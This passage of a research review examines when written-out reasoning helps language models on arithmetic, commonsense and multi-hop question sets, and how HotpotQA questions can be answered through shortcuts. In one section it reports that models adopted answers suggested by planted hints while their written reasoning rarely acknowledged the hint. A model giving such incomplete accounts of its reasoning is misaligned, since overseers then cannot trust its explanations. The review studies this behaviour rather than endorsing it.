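| StrategyQA | 68.7% → 73.0% | 85.5% → 84.5% | 68.6% → 73.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.2% → 77.9% | 87.3% → 86.5% | 74.9% → 68.5% |
| MuSiQue | 63.5% → 62.4% | 70.1% → 73.5% | 64.7% → 62.6% |

Written-out reasoning raised average scores by 52 points on GSM8K and 4 on StrategyQA, and lowered them by about a point on the other two sets. Correcting for yes/no guessing doubles the StrategyQA gain to just under nine points, still far below the gain on GSM8K. The StrategyQA gain seems real, since Sprague and colleagues found it statistically significant for 10 of the 14 models under a strict test. Llama 2 7B's gain, one of the larger ones, is doubtful. The model scored 31.2% with direct answers, well below the 50% that guessing would give, so many of its replies probably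 contained no readable yes or no.

HotpotQA was not among the 20 datasets. Ariel and colleagues tested 29 downloadable models on it in 2026, supplying the ten paragraphs and leaving out yes/no questions. The median gain from written-out reasoning was 0.7 points.

Sprague and colleagues found the same divide within MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge from law to physics. Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on it from 83.4% to 87.5%, and as much as 95% of the total gain came from cases in which the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Because this split depends partly on the response, it is better for describing where written reasoning helped than for predicting where it will help.

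### Is it the calculation?

Sprague and colleagues propose that written steps mainly help a model carry out a calculation and keep track of intermediate results. To test this, they had models write the plan for a GSM8K problem as a short Python program. In one problem, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly says that this is 20% too many, so the program has to divide 48 by 1.2. The model then either stated the result immediately, worked through the program in writing, or left a computer to run it.

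Having the plan did not account for most of the gain. Models that had written a correct program still needed to work through it, and in most settings running the program on a computer gave better results than the models' own working. This fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which models were better at writing an expression than at evaluating it.

Further support comes from GSM8K-Hard, which keeps GSM8K's stories but replaces the numbers with larger ones, so the plan stays the same and only the calculation gets harder. With written steps, the 14 models' average fell from 84.4% to 43.5%. Models may have seen the original problems in training, which could partly explain the drop, but memory seems unlikely to account for 41 points.

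The 2022 results suggest that written-out reasoning helps with more than calculation. Wei and colleagues used a calculator to correct the arithmetic in PaLM's written steps, which raised its GSM8K score only from 56.9% to 58.6%. Most of its remaining mistakes must have been in understanding the problem or in leaving out a step. The gain on StrategyQA also needs another explanation, since the last step there is often a simple comparison. When the question is whether a pear would sink in water, writing down the pear's density may help a model notice that density is what matters.

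The gains on the everyday questions may also be small because those questions are easier. One CommonsenseQA question asks in which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee, and Mexico is the only country among the options, so there is nothing to work out. Wei and colleagues saw a similar effect within arithmetic. PaLM gained nothing on one-step word problems, where it already scored 94.1%, but on problems with several steps it went from 42.2% to 94.7%. Needing several steps doesn't guarantee a gain, since MuSiQue questions need them and show none. Difficulty doesn't guarantee one either. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, most of Sprague and colleagues' models stayed near the 25% chance level with or without written steps.

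Scores near the ceiling explain some of the results for the best models. If a model can score at most about 93% on CommonsenseQA using common sense alone, GPT-4o, at 87.3%, had fewer than six points to gain. But Llama 3.1 8B had 18 points of room and lost six with written-out reasoning. On StrategyQA, the average model had more than 25 points of room and gained four.

Disputed answers could hide a small gain on CommonsenseQA. A model that reasons through a question may pick the sensible option when the official answer is a poor one. If that lowered its accuracy by ten points on the 22% of questions that people dispute, its overall score would fall by about two points, enough to turn a small gain into the small loss in the table. An effect of this size could not hide a gain as large as the one on GSM8K.

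### Direct answers that contain reasoning

All of these gains are measured correctly only if the model gives its direct answer without writing out any reasoning first. In 16 of 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing stopped the model from doing so. When they asked their 29 models for only the final answer, 43% of GSM8K replies ran past 16 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write). A judge model found at least one reasoning step in 63% of a sample of these long replies.

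So they also forced direct answers, by writing the start of each reply themselves and cutting the model off after 16 more tokens. For the commercial model Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, written-out reasoning raised the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 2.7 points over the direct answers they had requested and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. Among the 29 models, switching between these baselines reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs.

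Hidden reasoning in direct-answer baselines probably makes the difference in what written-out reasoning adds to arithmetic and yes/no questions look smaller than it is. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that switching off a model's reasoning mode works well on yes/no questions and less well as the answer format becomes more open. A GSM8K baseline is therefore more likely to include hidden reasoning than a StrategyQA one. However, Sprague and colleagues checked that their direct answers came early in the reply, and the average direct-answer accuracy of 32% on GSM8K suggests that those answers involved little hidden reasoning.

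### Are the steps right when the answer is?

On GSM8K, chains of thought that end in the right answer are usually sound. Wei and colleagues read 50 such chains from LaMDA, and all but one or two were sound (the paper gives both figures). One flawed chain was for a problem about how many of 36 penguins are still sunbathing after a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. LaMDA correctly calculated that each group has 12 penguins, then gave 12 as its answer without calculating how many were left, which is also 12. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) likewise found a wrong step with a right final answer in only 1.2% of the samples in its arithmetic experiments.

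Wei and colleagues warned that this would not carry over to multiple-choice and yes/no questions, where a model can much more easily reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The steps are also harder to check, because a step can fail in more than one way. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) had people label each step for relevance, type and logic. In one example, a model gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion follows logically, but the figure for Texas is wrong.

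For multi-hop questions, *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) compared models' reasoning with the hops required by questions from HotpotQA and two similar sets. Only 50–68% of the reasoning was fully correct on comparison questions, but 94–100% was on questions that combine a bridge entity with a comparison, which sound harder. Irrelevant steps at the beginning or end made up 25–45% of the errors on comparison questions, and such steps don't necessarily make the answer wrong. A low score for the steps may therefore partly reflect a model that continues reasoning after it has the information it needs.

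*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 967 four-hop questions, each broken into four simpler questions with answers, which trained students checked and corrected over about 300 hours. In one example, the task is to name a political party in the country of the author of the play *Candida*. The party was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a committee of 3 from 7 people. The author is Bernard Shaw, from Ireland, there are 35 such committees, and the party founded in 1933 is Fine Gael.

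With four options to choose from, written reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 49.2% to 70.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 55.4% to 73.1%. But every question contains a mathematical hop, so these questions are a poor match for HotpotQA, and the gains do not show that written steps help with combining facts alone. Help with calculation would explain them at least as well.

Gu and colleagues gave models each step of a question separately, along with the answers to the earlier steps. With written reasoning, GPT-5.4 got between 92.7% and 95.7% right on the first three steps but only 79.6% on the last. They then grouped the full questions by how many steps the models had missed. When the models had missed none, direct answers to the full question were right only about 60% of the time, and written reasoning added 21.9 points. When they had missed three, it did not help (−0.7 points). Written reasoning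 can help a model use the facts it has, but it helps little when the facts are missing. This might be why it adds so little on StrategyQA, if models fail there mostly because they lack a fact, but *Omanic* did not test that.

These figures measure how well models answer the separate questions, and a model may reason through different steps when it writes its own chain. They also depend on the multiple-choice format. Without answer choices, Claude Sonnet 4.6's exact-match score fell from 20.7% to 14.8% when it wrote out its reasoning, perhaps because of how it phrased its answers.

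### Does the answer depend on the steps?

A model could write sound reasoning steps even if its answer was already determined before it wrote them. *Bypassing the Rationale* tests for this by changing the model's internal state. The researchers ran a model on a StrategyQA question with a chain of thought and again without one. They then copied the internal state from the second run into the first at the positions of the reasoning tokens, one layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. That probability should fall if the answer depends on the written steps.

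Overwriting any part of a network may do some damage, so they repeated the test on the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. Their index compares the two drops, measured in log-probability:

index = (drop from reasoning tokens − drop from other tokens) / (drop from reasoning tokens + drop from other tokens)

If overwriting the reasoning causes a drop of 0.3 and overwriting other tokens causes a drop of 0.1, the index is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The index is 0 when overwriting the reasoning causes no larger a drop than overwriting other tokens, or when both drops are tiny.

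Averaged over layers, the index for 11 mostly small models ranged from 0.000 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE. Model size did not predict the index. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which Microsoft trained to reason, scored 0.082, while the ordinary Phi-4, nearly four times as large, scored 0.007. In most models the effect was concentrated in a few layers, so a model with a low average may still have a strong effect in some layers. On GSM8K, problems that needed longer calculations tended to have a higher index.

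The models may have used their reasoning despite the low numbers. As the researchers acknowledge, a model could have read the steps in an early layer and stored what it needed elsewhere, where later swaps would miss it. Their detailed layer-by-layer plots cover only 20 questions per model. The table gives identical figures in every column for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, which looks like a copying error.

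*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler test that needs no access to the network's layers. It compared the answer a model would give before its chain of thought with the one it gave afterwards, on StrategyQA, CommonsenseQA and several harder datasets. Ordinary chat models changed their answer in 25% of cases, and models trained to reason at length in 24%. *Distilled* models, which are trained to copy the long reasoning of a stronger model, changed theirs in 65%.

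A model may consider alternatives and return to its first choice, so the reasoning steps may have had an effect even if the answer didn't change. The researchers therefore also tracked the model's confidence in its final answer after each step. On StrategyQA, confidence barely changed for the chat models and rose for the distilled ones, often sharply near the end of the reasoning.

They also planted hints, such as a line saying a Stanford professor favours a particular option, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B's reasoning almost never mentioned the hint's influence (a score of 0.02, where 1 means always). Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, scored 0.40. So the written steps can leave out what decided an answer, even when the answer depends on them.

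### Models trained to reason at length

Long reasoning has improved results greatly on some tests but much less on these question sets. The table shows results for four models of the same size from Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study, before and after written reasoning. The last column covers logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam.

| Model | Type | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | LSAT puzzles |
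|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 69% → 78% | 87% → 86% | 34% → 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 71% → 78% | 85% → 84% | 32% → 89% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 73% → 81% | 84% → 87% | 40% → 93% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 47% → 78% | 19% → 86% | 37% → 80% |

The two reasoning models gained more than 50 points on the puzzles, while the chat model gained 2. On StrategyQA, they gained no more than the chat model did. The distilled model gained 67 points on CommonsenseQA, but this only raised it from chance to the chat model's score without reasoning. It had apparently become worse at answering directly, so its gain is weak evidence of what the questions require.

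Newer models may gain a little more from written-out reasoning on CommonsenseQA than older ones did. In the 200-question test by Duan and colleagues, the three models tested with and without it gained between 3.5 and 10.5 points. On arithmetic the gains have shrunk, and Qwen4-Max gained only 6.1 points on GSM8K even compared with forced answers.

Reasoning at length now seems to help more on multi-hop questions answered from memory than it did in 2024. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Both modes did about equally well on the separate sub-questions, but the reasoning mode was clearly better on the combined question. This agrees with the *Omanic* result for questions whose facts a model knows.

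*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that reasoning raised most models' accuracy on FRAMES, a set of multi-hop questions, and helped less on SimpleQA, where each question asks for a single fact. Some of the gain on FRAMES may come from models answering more questions. GPT-5 declined to answer 75% of the FRAMES questions when it did almost no reasoning, and a declined question counts as a miss even if the model had learned the facts.

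Beyond a fairly short length, more reasoning adds little accuracy. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), accuracy on MuSiQue and FRAMES was often nearly as high with 1,000 or 2,000 tokens of reasoning as with 5,000 or 10,000.

Written-out reasoning can even hurt performance when a model has to search for its facts. According to *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026), reasoning mode helped systems that search without special training, most of all on multi-hop questions. Search-R1, an agent trained to search, did slightly worse on average with reasoning mode on. It used far more tokens for reasoning and ran fewer searches, and doubling the space allowed for reasoning only made it write more.

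## Answering multi-hop questions without connecting the facts

Ariel and colleagues found that written-out reasoning adds very little on HotpotQA when models have the paragraphs. This may be because many HotpotQA questions take less reasoning than their writers intended.

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) prints one question along with the ten paragraphs supplied for answering it. The question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat is protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a Congolese nature reserve. A solver is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that the bonobo was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee. The other eight paragraphs are distractors about places, mostly nature reserves and Caribbean islands, apparently because the search program that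 chose them matched words such as "Réserve Naturelle". Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a solver can find the answer by looking for an animal with a former name, without using the paragraph about the reserve.

### When one paragraph is enough

Min and colleagues tested this shortcut with a version of BERT that read the question with one paragraph at a time, so it could not combine information from different paragraphs. For each paragraph, the model produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. Its final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest such score. The model reached an F1 of 67.1 in the distractor setting, compared with 69.8 for the best system on HotpotQA's official ranking in March 2019 and 58.3 for the reading model from the original HotpotQA paper.

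People can use the shortcut too. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in language processing. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.4. Another group saw nine, without the needed paragraph that did not contain the answer, and scored 82.1. Different people took the two versions, so the true drop could be a few points larger or smaller, but it is clearly small for removing a fact the question is supposed to require.

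The researchers then read 100 bridge questions along with their paragraphs and sorted them by the least a solver could get away with.

| What a solver needs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% | In which city the university is where the psychologist Ralph Hefferline taught |
| One paragraph, because the distractor paragraphs contain no rival answer | 35% | Which government post the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* held |
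| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% | Which industrialist, the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures |
| One paragraph, because the question asks for a single fact | 8% | When the band Poison released "Shut Up, Make Love" |
| Unclear, because the reference answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% | |

Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government post, so a solver can answer without using the film. This shortcut fails on the Hefferline question only because its distractor paragraphs mention other universities. Kaiser Ventures had one founder, so a solver can ignore the rest of the description in that question, whatever the other paragraphs contain.

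Yang and colleagues had judged that 6% of a mixed sample of questions needed only one paragraph. In the table, 34% of bridge questions need only one, whatever the distractor paragraphs contain. The samples differ, but the gap is probably mainly because Yang and colleagues looked for the reasoning each question was written to require, while Min and colleagues looked for the easiest way to answer it.

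The one-paragraph model still reached an F1 of 52.1, down from 67.1, when Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name", which is enough to pick out the right paragraph.

Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. The researchers sorted them automatically and found that 45% always need both paragraphs, as in "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" The one-paragraph model scored 54.5 on these, about what guessing between the two names would give. Another 36% sometimes need both. For example, one paragraph is enough to answer whether *Hot Rod* and *The Memory of Our People* are both magazines if it shows that one of them isn't. The model scored 56.2 on this group. It scored 70.5 on the 17% that can always be answered from one paragraph, such as which of two writers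 came from England.

Some HotpotQA questions can be answered from a single sentence. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) trained a model to score each sentence against the question separately and pick the one containing the answer. It picked correctly for 57.2% of the development questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks which city has the head office of the hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of. The bridge entity is the Oberoi Group, but the sentence about the group's head office in Delhi shares so many words with the question that a model can find it without connecting the family to the company.

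Chen and Durrett acknowledge that this test somewhat overstates the problem, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers and the solver may need another fact to choose between them. The same model found the right sentence for 88.0% of questions in SQuAD, where one paragraph is normally meant to be enough. HotpotQA is therefore harder to answer from single sentences than an ordinary reading test.

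Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test, adding nine names drawn at random from the paragraphs as wrong options. A model given only the question and options was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Two models that also read the paragraphs got 68.8% and 70.0%. Most of the options were probably the wrong kind of thing to be the answer, as with CommonsenseQA's random wrong options.

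### Measuring disconnected reasoning

A high score from a deliberately limited model shows that the shortcuts exist, but a model that can read all the paragraphs together might not use them. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to estimate how much of any model's score could come from such shortcuts.

*Disconnected reasoning* means finding each supporting fact separately, without using one to find or interpret the other. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* illustrates it with a question about which country became independent when the Cold War started. The supporting facts are that the Cold War started in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947. A model that connects the facts uses the year from the first to choose the second. But if only one paragraph mentions a country becoming independent, a model can answer "India"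 without using the Cold War's start date. It can also find the Cold War paragraph separately and submit both paragraphs as its evidence.

To detect when a model answers without connecting the facts, the researchers withhold each needed fact in turn. If a question has two supporting facts, the model answers it twice, each time with one of the needed paragraphs removed. A simple rule then combines the two outputs by keeping the answer in which the model was more confident and pooling the supporting facts it found on both attempts.

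For the bonobo question, the first attempt leaves out the paragraph about the reserve. The remaining text describes one animal, so the model might answer "pygmy chimpanzee" with high confidence. The second attempt leaves out the paragraph about bonobos, and the model might answer "Lomako Forest Reserve" with low confidence. The rule keeps the more confident answer, "pygmy chimpanzee", which is right. The model never had both facts at once, so it can't have connected them.

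The general definition covers questions with more than two supporting facts. Let *C* be all the paragraphs and *F* the supporting facts among them. A model's reasoning on a question counts as disconnected if there is some way to divide *F* into two non-empty parts, *F*₁ and *F*₂, such that:

combine(output on *C* without *F*₂, output on *C* without *F*₁) = correct output

A question's *k* supporting facts can be split into two non-empty groups in 2^(*k*−1) − 1 ways, which is one way for two facts, three for three and seven for four. If the combined output is right for any split, the question counts as solvable by disconnected reasoning.

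For each question, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of two F1 values, one from the normal test and one from the combined outputs. The average of these lower values is the part of the model's score that disconnected reasoning could account for, and the remainder is the part that needed connected facts. A correct answer therefore counts as connected reasoning only if the model gets the question wrong when it doesn't see both facts together.

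After training on HotpotQA, XLNet, a 2019 language model that can read long texts, had an F1 of 71.9, but only 17.5 of those points needed connected facts. HotpotQA's much simpler 2018 model got about as many points from connecting facts. On a stricter score that also requires the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the older model, but only 3 of those points came from connected reasoning. Most of the apparent progress between 2018 and 2020 may have been in finding facts one at a time.

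HotpotQA's requirement to submit evidence does not prevent models from answering without connecting the facts. After training on questions with one needed paragraph missing, XLNet reached an F1 of 91.2 for identifying the supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for the supporting sentences, again by combining what it found separately.

The measure works as expected on a model that can't connect facts across paragraphs. A version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time scored nearly the same on the combined outputs as in the normal test. The result is harder to interpret for a model that can either connect the facts or guess without connecting them. XLNet may have connected the reserve to the bonobo when it saw both paragraphs and guessed well when it saw only one, and the measure would still count its answer as disconnected. The 17.5 points are therefore better read as the minimum XLNet scored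 by connecting facts, and the other 54.4 as what it could have scored without doing so.

Trivedi and colleagues point out a second problem, which is that models remember facts from training. A model that learned in training that the Lomako reserve protects bonobos still has both facts after the researchers remove the paragraph, and it may connect them properly. The measure would also count this as a shortcut. This was probably a minor problem for XLNet, but it is serious for large language models, which have learned much of Wikipedia.

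### Harder distractor paragraphs and missing evidence

Min and colleagues classified 35% of bridge questions as easy because their distractor paragraphs are weak, which suggests that better distractors would fix these questions. For each question, the researchers took the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched its words and used their one-paragraph model to select the eight that looked most likely to contain the answer. About 10% of the selected paragraphs had been among the original distractors.

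The model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 when the researchers retrained it on questions with distractor paragraphs chosen in the same way. They then used only distractors about the same type of thing as the needed paragraphs, for example only people. The original model's F1 fell to 40.7, and a retrained model reached 58.4. So the original model had relied on cues that the new distractors removed, but a retrained model could find others. Some of these must be in the questions themselves, since no distractor can make the Kaiser Ventures question require two facts.

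Adding more paragraphs didn't solve the problem either. The one-paragraph model still scored 53.1 when given 500 paragraphs found by searching Wikipedia plus the two needed ones. It scored 39.1 on the search results alone, which often lacked the needed paragraphs.

Trivedi and colleagues tried a different fix, reasoning that a model that connects facts should be able to detect when one is missing. They replaced each question with three versions. One keeps both supporting paragraphs and drops an irrelevant one, so that all three are about the same length. The other two each lack one supporting paragraph. The model must classify the paragraphs in each version as sufficient or insufficient, and it gets no credit for the question unless all three labels are right. A model that gives every version the same label therefore scores zero.

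After training for disconnected reasoning, XLNet could still score 40.7 points on this version, down from 59.8 on the original. A model can check separately whether there is a paragraph about the reserve and one about an animal with a former name, and output "sufficient" if it finds both. Adding distractor paragraphs written to fool one-paragraph models to the sufficiency test reduced the score from disconnected reasoning a little further. On a score that combines answers and supporting sentences, disconnected reasoning could earn 47 points with the distractor paragraphs alone, 36 with the sufficiency test alone and 33 with both.

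Some labels in the sufficiency test must also be wrong. If the researchers remove the paragraph about shipbuilding from the Kaiser Ventures question, the other paragraph still names the founder, so a careful reader would call it sufficient and disagree with the label. If about a third of bridge questions need only one paragraph, a model that reasons perfectly would often lose points this way.

### Building questions that need both facts

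Other researchers concluded that building new questions would be easier than repairing old ones. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used templates and Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia, to build 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of 192,606 questions. For example, Wikidata records that Summit Entertainment distributed the film *La La Land* and that Bernd Eichinger founded Summit Entertainment. A template turns these facts into a question about who founded the company that distributed the film.

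The construction rules were meant to prevent the known shortcuts. The paragraph on the film has to mention the company but not its founder. The researchers discarded comparison templates whose questions could be answered from one paragraph, and chose distractor paragraphs about the same types of things as the paragraphs needed for the answer.

Ho and colleagues tested a one-paragraph BERT model, which scored 55.9 on the new set and 64.6 on HotpotQA. The lower score is a modest improvement, but it applies only to the hardest part of the new set. They had first used a one-paragraph model to sort the questions, put the 154,878 (80%) it solved in the training data, and taken the test questions from the rest. So even with these rules, a model that read one paragraph at a time could answer most of the questions.

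Building from a database also introduces errors. The researchers checked 100 questions and found 8 whose Wikipedia text did not support the Wikidata fact. In one, Wikidata records Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's husband, but the sentence from her article says only that she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation.

MuSiQue (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), which researchers often use alongside HotpotQA, takes a stricter approach. It starts with simple questions from five existing datasets, each answerable from one Wikipedia paragraph, and pairs questions where the answer to one appears in the wording of the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and another question asks who succeeded Sam Nujoma. Together they make a two-hop question about who succeeded Namibia's first president, and the answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Longer chains use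 up to four simple questions.

Suppose a model gets each step of a question right with probability *p*, and can guess the last step with probability *r* without doing the earlier ones. It completes all *k* steps with probability *p*^*k*, which is about 66% for four steps with *p* = 0.9. If it could guess the last step 70% of the time, it would do better by skipping the first three. Connected reasoning is more accurate than guessing only if *r* is less than *p*^*k*, and this is harder to achieve as chains get longer.

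So they used models to filter the pairs. They blanked out the link in the second question, leaving "Who succeeded ___?", and discarded the pair if two trained models could generally answer it from ten paragraphs. They also discarded the pair if models could answer the first question without any paragraph. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed, which suggests that most pairs of linked facts don't make a question that needs both.

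To build MuSiQue, crowd workers rewrote each chain of single-hop questions as one question, producing 24,814 questions. Each comes with 20 paragraphs, and the irrelevant ones were taken from other questions in the dataset. Because a paragraph that is irrelevant to one question is needed for another, a model can't tell from the paragraph alone whether it matters.

The table shows how far various shortcuts get on the three sets, all after training on roughly 20,000 questions, and how well people do.

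| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that reads the paragraphs but not the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

In the second row, a model got half the points on 2WikiMultiHopQA without seeing the question. It also identified the supporting paragraphs almost perfectly, with an F1 of 92.0, so they must differ visibly from the distractor paragraphs. Nearly a third of the answers are yes or no, which may also have helped.

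MuSiQue is much less open to shortcuts by all three measures, but partly because models score lower on it in general. The model used to measure disconnected reasoning scored 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue when it read normally, and disconnected reasoning could earn about 80% of the normal score on both. An experiment on the filter gives clearer evidence of its value. A model that read everything beat the one-paragraph model by only 1.4 points without the filter (60.6 to 59.2) and by about 10 points with it (42.3 to 32.0).

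Trivedi and colleagues also made an unanswerable version of each question by choosing one step and making sure that no paragraph contained its answer. This is safer than removing a marked paragraph, because another paragraph might repeat the fact. A person who checked 50 examples agreed with the label on 45. When a model had to answer the original question and reject the unanswerable one, the one-paragraph model scored 2.3 and the best model scored 34.8.

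### Large language models and false reasoning paths

Nearly all of these results come from models trained on thousands of questions from the same dataset they were tested on, so the models could learn its shortcuts. A chat model that answers from general training might not have learned them. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) checked whether the older findings still applied in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*.

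The paper's main test model was Meta's Llama-2-13B (2023). It still scored 44.2 on HotpotQA questions with one of the needed paragraphs removed, a test from Trivedi and colleagues, compared with 68.7 on a set of original questions. The 24-point drop is a rough figure because the two sets have different sizes (5,000 and 4,174 questions) and the same model scored only about 51 in the paper's other baseline tests. The result still shows that a model can exploit HotpotQA's shortcuts without special training on HotpotQA.

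The researchers also split 1,000 questions into their two steps. Llama-2-13B had failed at least one step in about a fifth of the questions it answered correctly, compared with close to half for older models trained on HotpotQA. In a quarter of all the questions, both steps were right but the full answer was wrong.

AddDoc, an older attack on HotpotQA models, adds paragraphs that share many words with the question and the text needed to answer it but lead to a wrong answer. It had lowered the scores of models trained on HotpotQA, but three downloadable models, Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral 8x7B, scored the same or slightly better with the added paragraphs. Nothing linked these paragraphs to the rest of the text, which may be why they didn't mislead the three models.

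Bhuiya and colleagues built false paths with two linked steps. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. According to the real paragraphs, they played at the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which seats 3,677. The researchers changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two new paragraphs. In one, the team plays its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and in the other, this arena holds 4,500. A solver who misses the word "home" can follow this path to the wrong number.

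| F1 | Original paragraphs | With false paths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 |

The false paragraphs replaced existing distractor paragraphs, so the text did not get longer. With four false paragraphs instead of two, GPT-3.5's score nearly halved, from 78.5 to 43.1. GPT-4 lost 14 points in the same test, although it had helped to write the paragraphs. The researchers inspected a sample and discarded 13 questions whose new paragraphs contradicted the real ones. In a separate study, people could still pick the right answer without difficulty.

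Paragraphs forming a complete false path lowered the scores of three of the four chat models more than unrelated false paragraphs did. Llama-2-13B lost 15 points with the complete paths and 7 with the unrelated paragraphs. A model that only looks for an arena's capacity should be misled equally by both, so the difference suggests that these three models often follow a link from one paragraph to another but do not check each detail of the question along the way. The fourth model, GPT-3.5, lost slightly more with the unrelated paragraphs.

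### Tests on newer models

False paths still lower the scores of newer models, but perhaps by less. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) replaced the facts in MuSiQue's chains with invented ones and had a language model rewrite the paragraphs to match. It then added one false path for each hop, branching off at that hop. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exact-match answers to 59.1% of the original questions, 50.9% with the invented facts and 47.7% once the false paths were added. The paper's main results give 44.3% for what appears to be the same final test, so the false paths may have lowered the score by anywhere from 3 to 7 points.

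The invented facts lowered the score by more than 8 points. The model may have been using remembered facts to fill gaps in its reading, and these no longer helped. Faults in the machine-written paragraphs could also explain some of the drop.

Yun and colleagues also describe a language model using the old kind of shortcut. They asked it in which county Mark Dismore was born and gave it a paragraph saying only that the city of Greenfield is in Hancock County, Indiana. The model correctly answered "Hancock County", but when they asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. It had apparently answered the first question by returning the county named in the paragraph.

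Models also fail on multi-hop questions for reasons that have little to do with connecting facts. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, gave small models 18 paragraphs and varied where the two needed ones appeared. On MuSiQue, Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of questions correctly when both were among the first six, 18.7% when both were in the middle, and 21.5% when there was one in each place. An instruction naming the two needed paragraphs raised scores by 5 to 11 points when the evidence was near the end. Many of the failures therefore came from overlooking a paragraph.

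That instruction also makes the rest of the task easier, because the model has two paragraphs to think about instead of 18, so Zhang and colleagues treat the gain as an upper limit on the improvement from finding overlooked evidence. When Qwen3-8B could reason at length before answering, it did as well with all 18 paragraphs as with only the two needed ones. Long reasoning may therefore help on MuSiQue by giving a model more chances to find evidence it missed.

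Noticing that a fact is missing seems harder. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) applies a test like the sufficiency test to language puzzles, removing one example that the solution depends on. Three leading models almost never declined to answer, although they were instructed to if they had too little information. Their scores fell only slightly. Language puzzles differ from HotpotQA questions, and a model may be able to work around a missing example but not a missing fact. But if models answered incomplete HotpotQA questions as readily, they would score near zero on the three-version test.

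Another kind of audit swaps the evidence. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao (2026) gives each question the paragraphs of some other question and measures how far accuracy falls:

evidence effect = accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with swapped evidence

An effect near zero suggests that models can pass a benchmark without reading the evidence. For HotpotQA the effect was at most 0.002, but the models in this experiment were predicting a label, not answering HotpotQA questions. Shao had assigned the label by rules, from the type of question, the type of answer and the number of supporting facts. In the test data, 578 of the 600 questions had the same label, so always choosing it would be right 96% of the time. Shao treats the result as a warning about lopsided labels, and it gives no information about real HotpotQA scores.

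On SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, swapping the evidence didn't change the accuracy of a simple word-counting model but lowered BERT's by 37 points. A weak model can therefore make a benchmark's evidence look unimportant, so an audit should use a strong one.

The bonobo question can be answered from one paragraph, but even a well-run swap would miss this. A solver given another question's paragraphs would no longer see the mention of the pygmy chimpanzee, so its score would fall and the question would pass as one that depends on its evidence. Removing the supposedly needed paragraphs one at a time, as Trivedi and colleagues did, reveals the problem.

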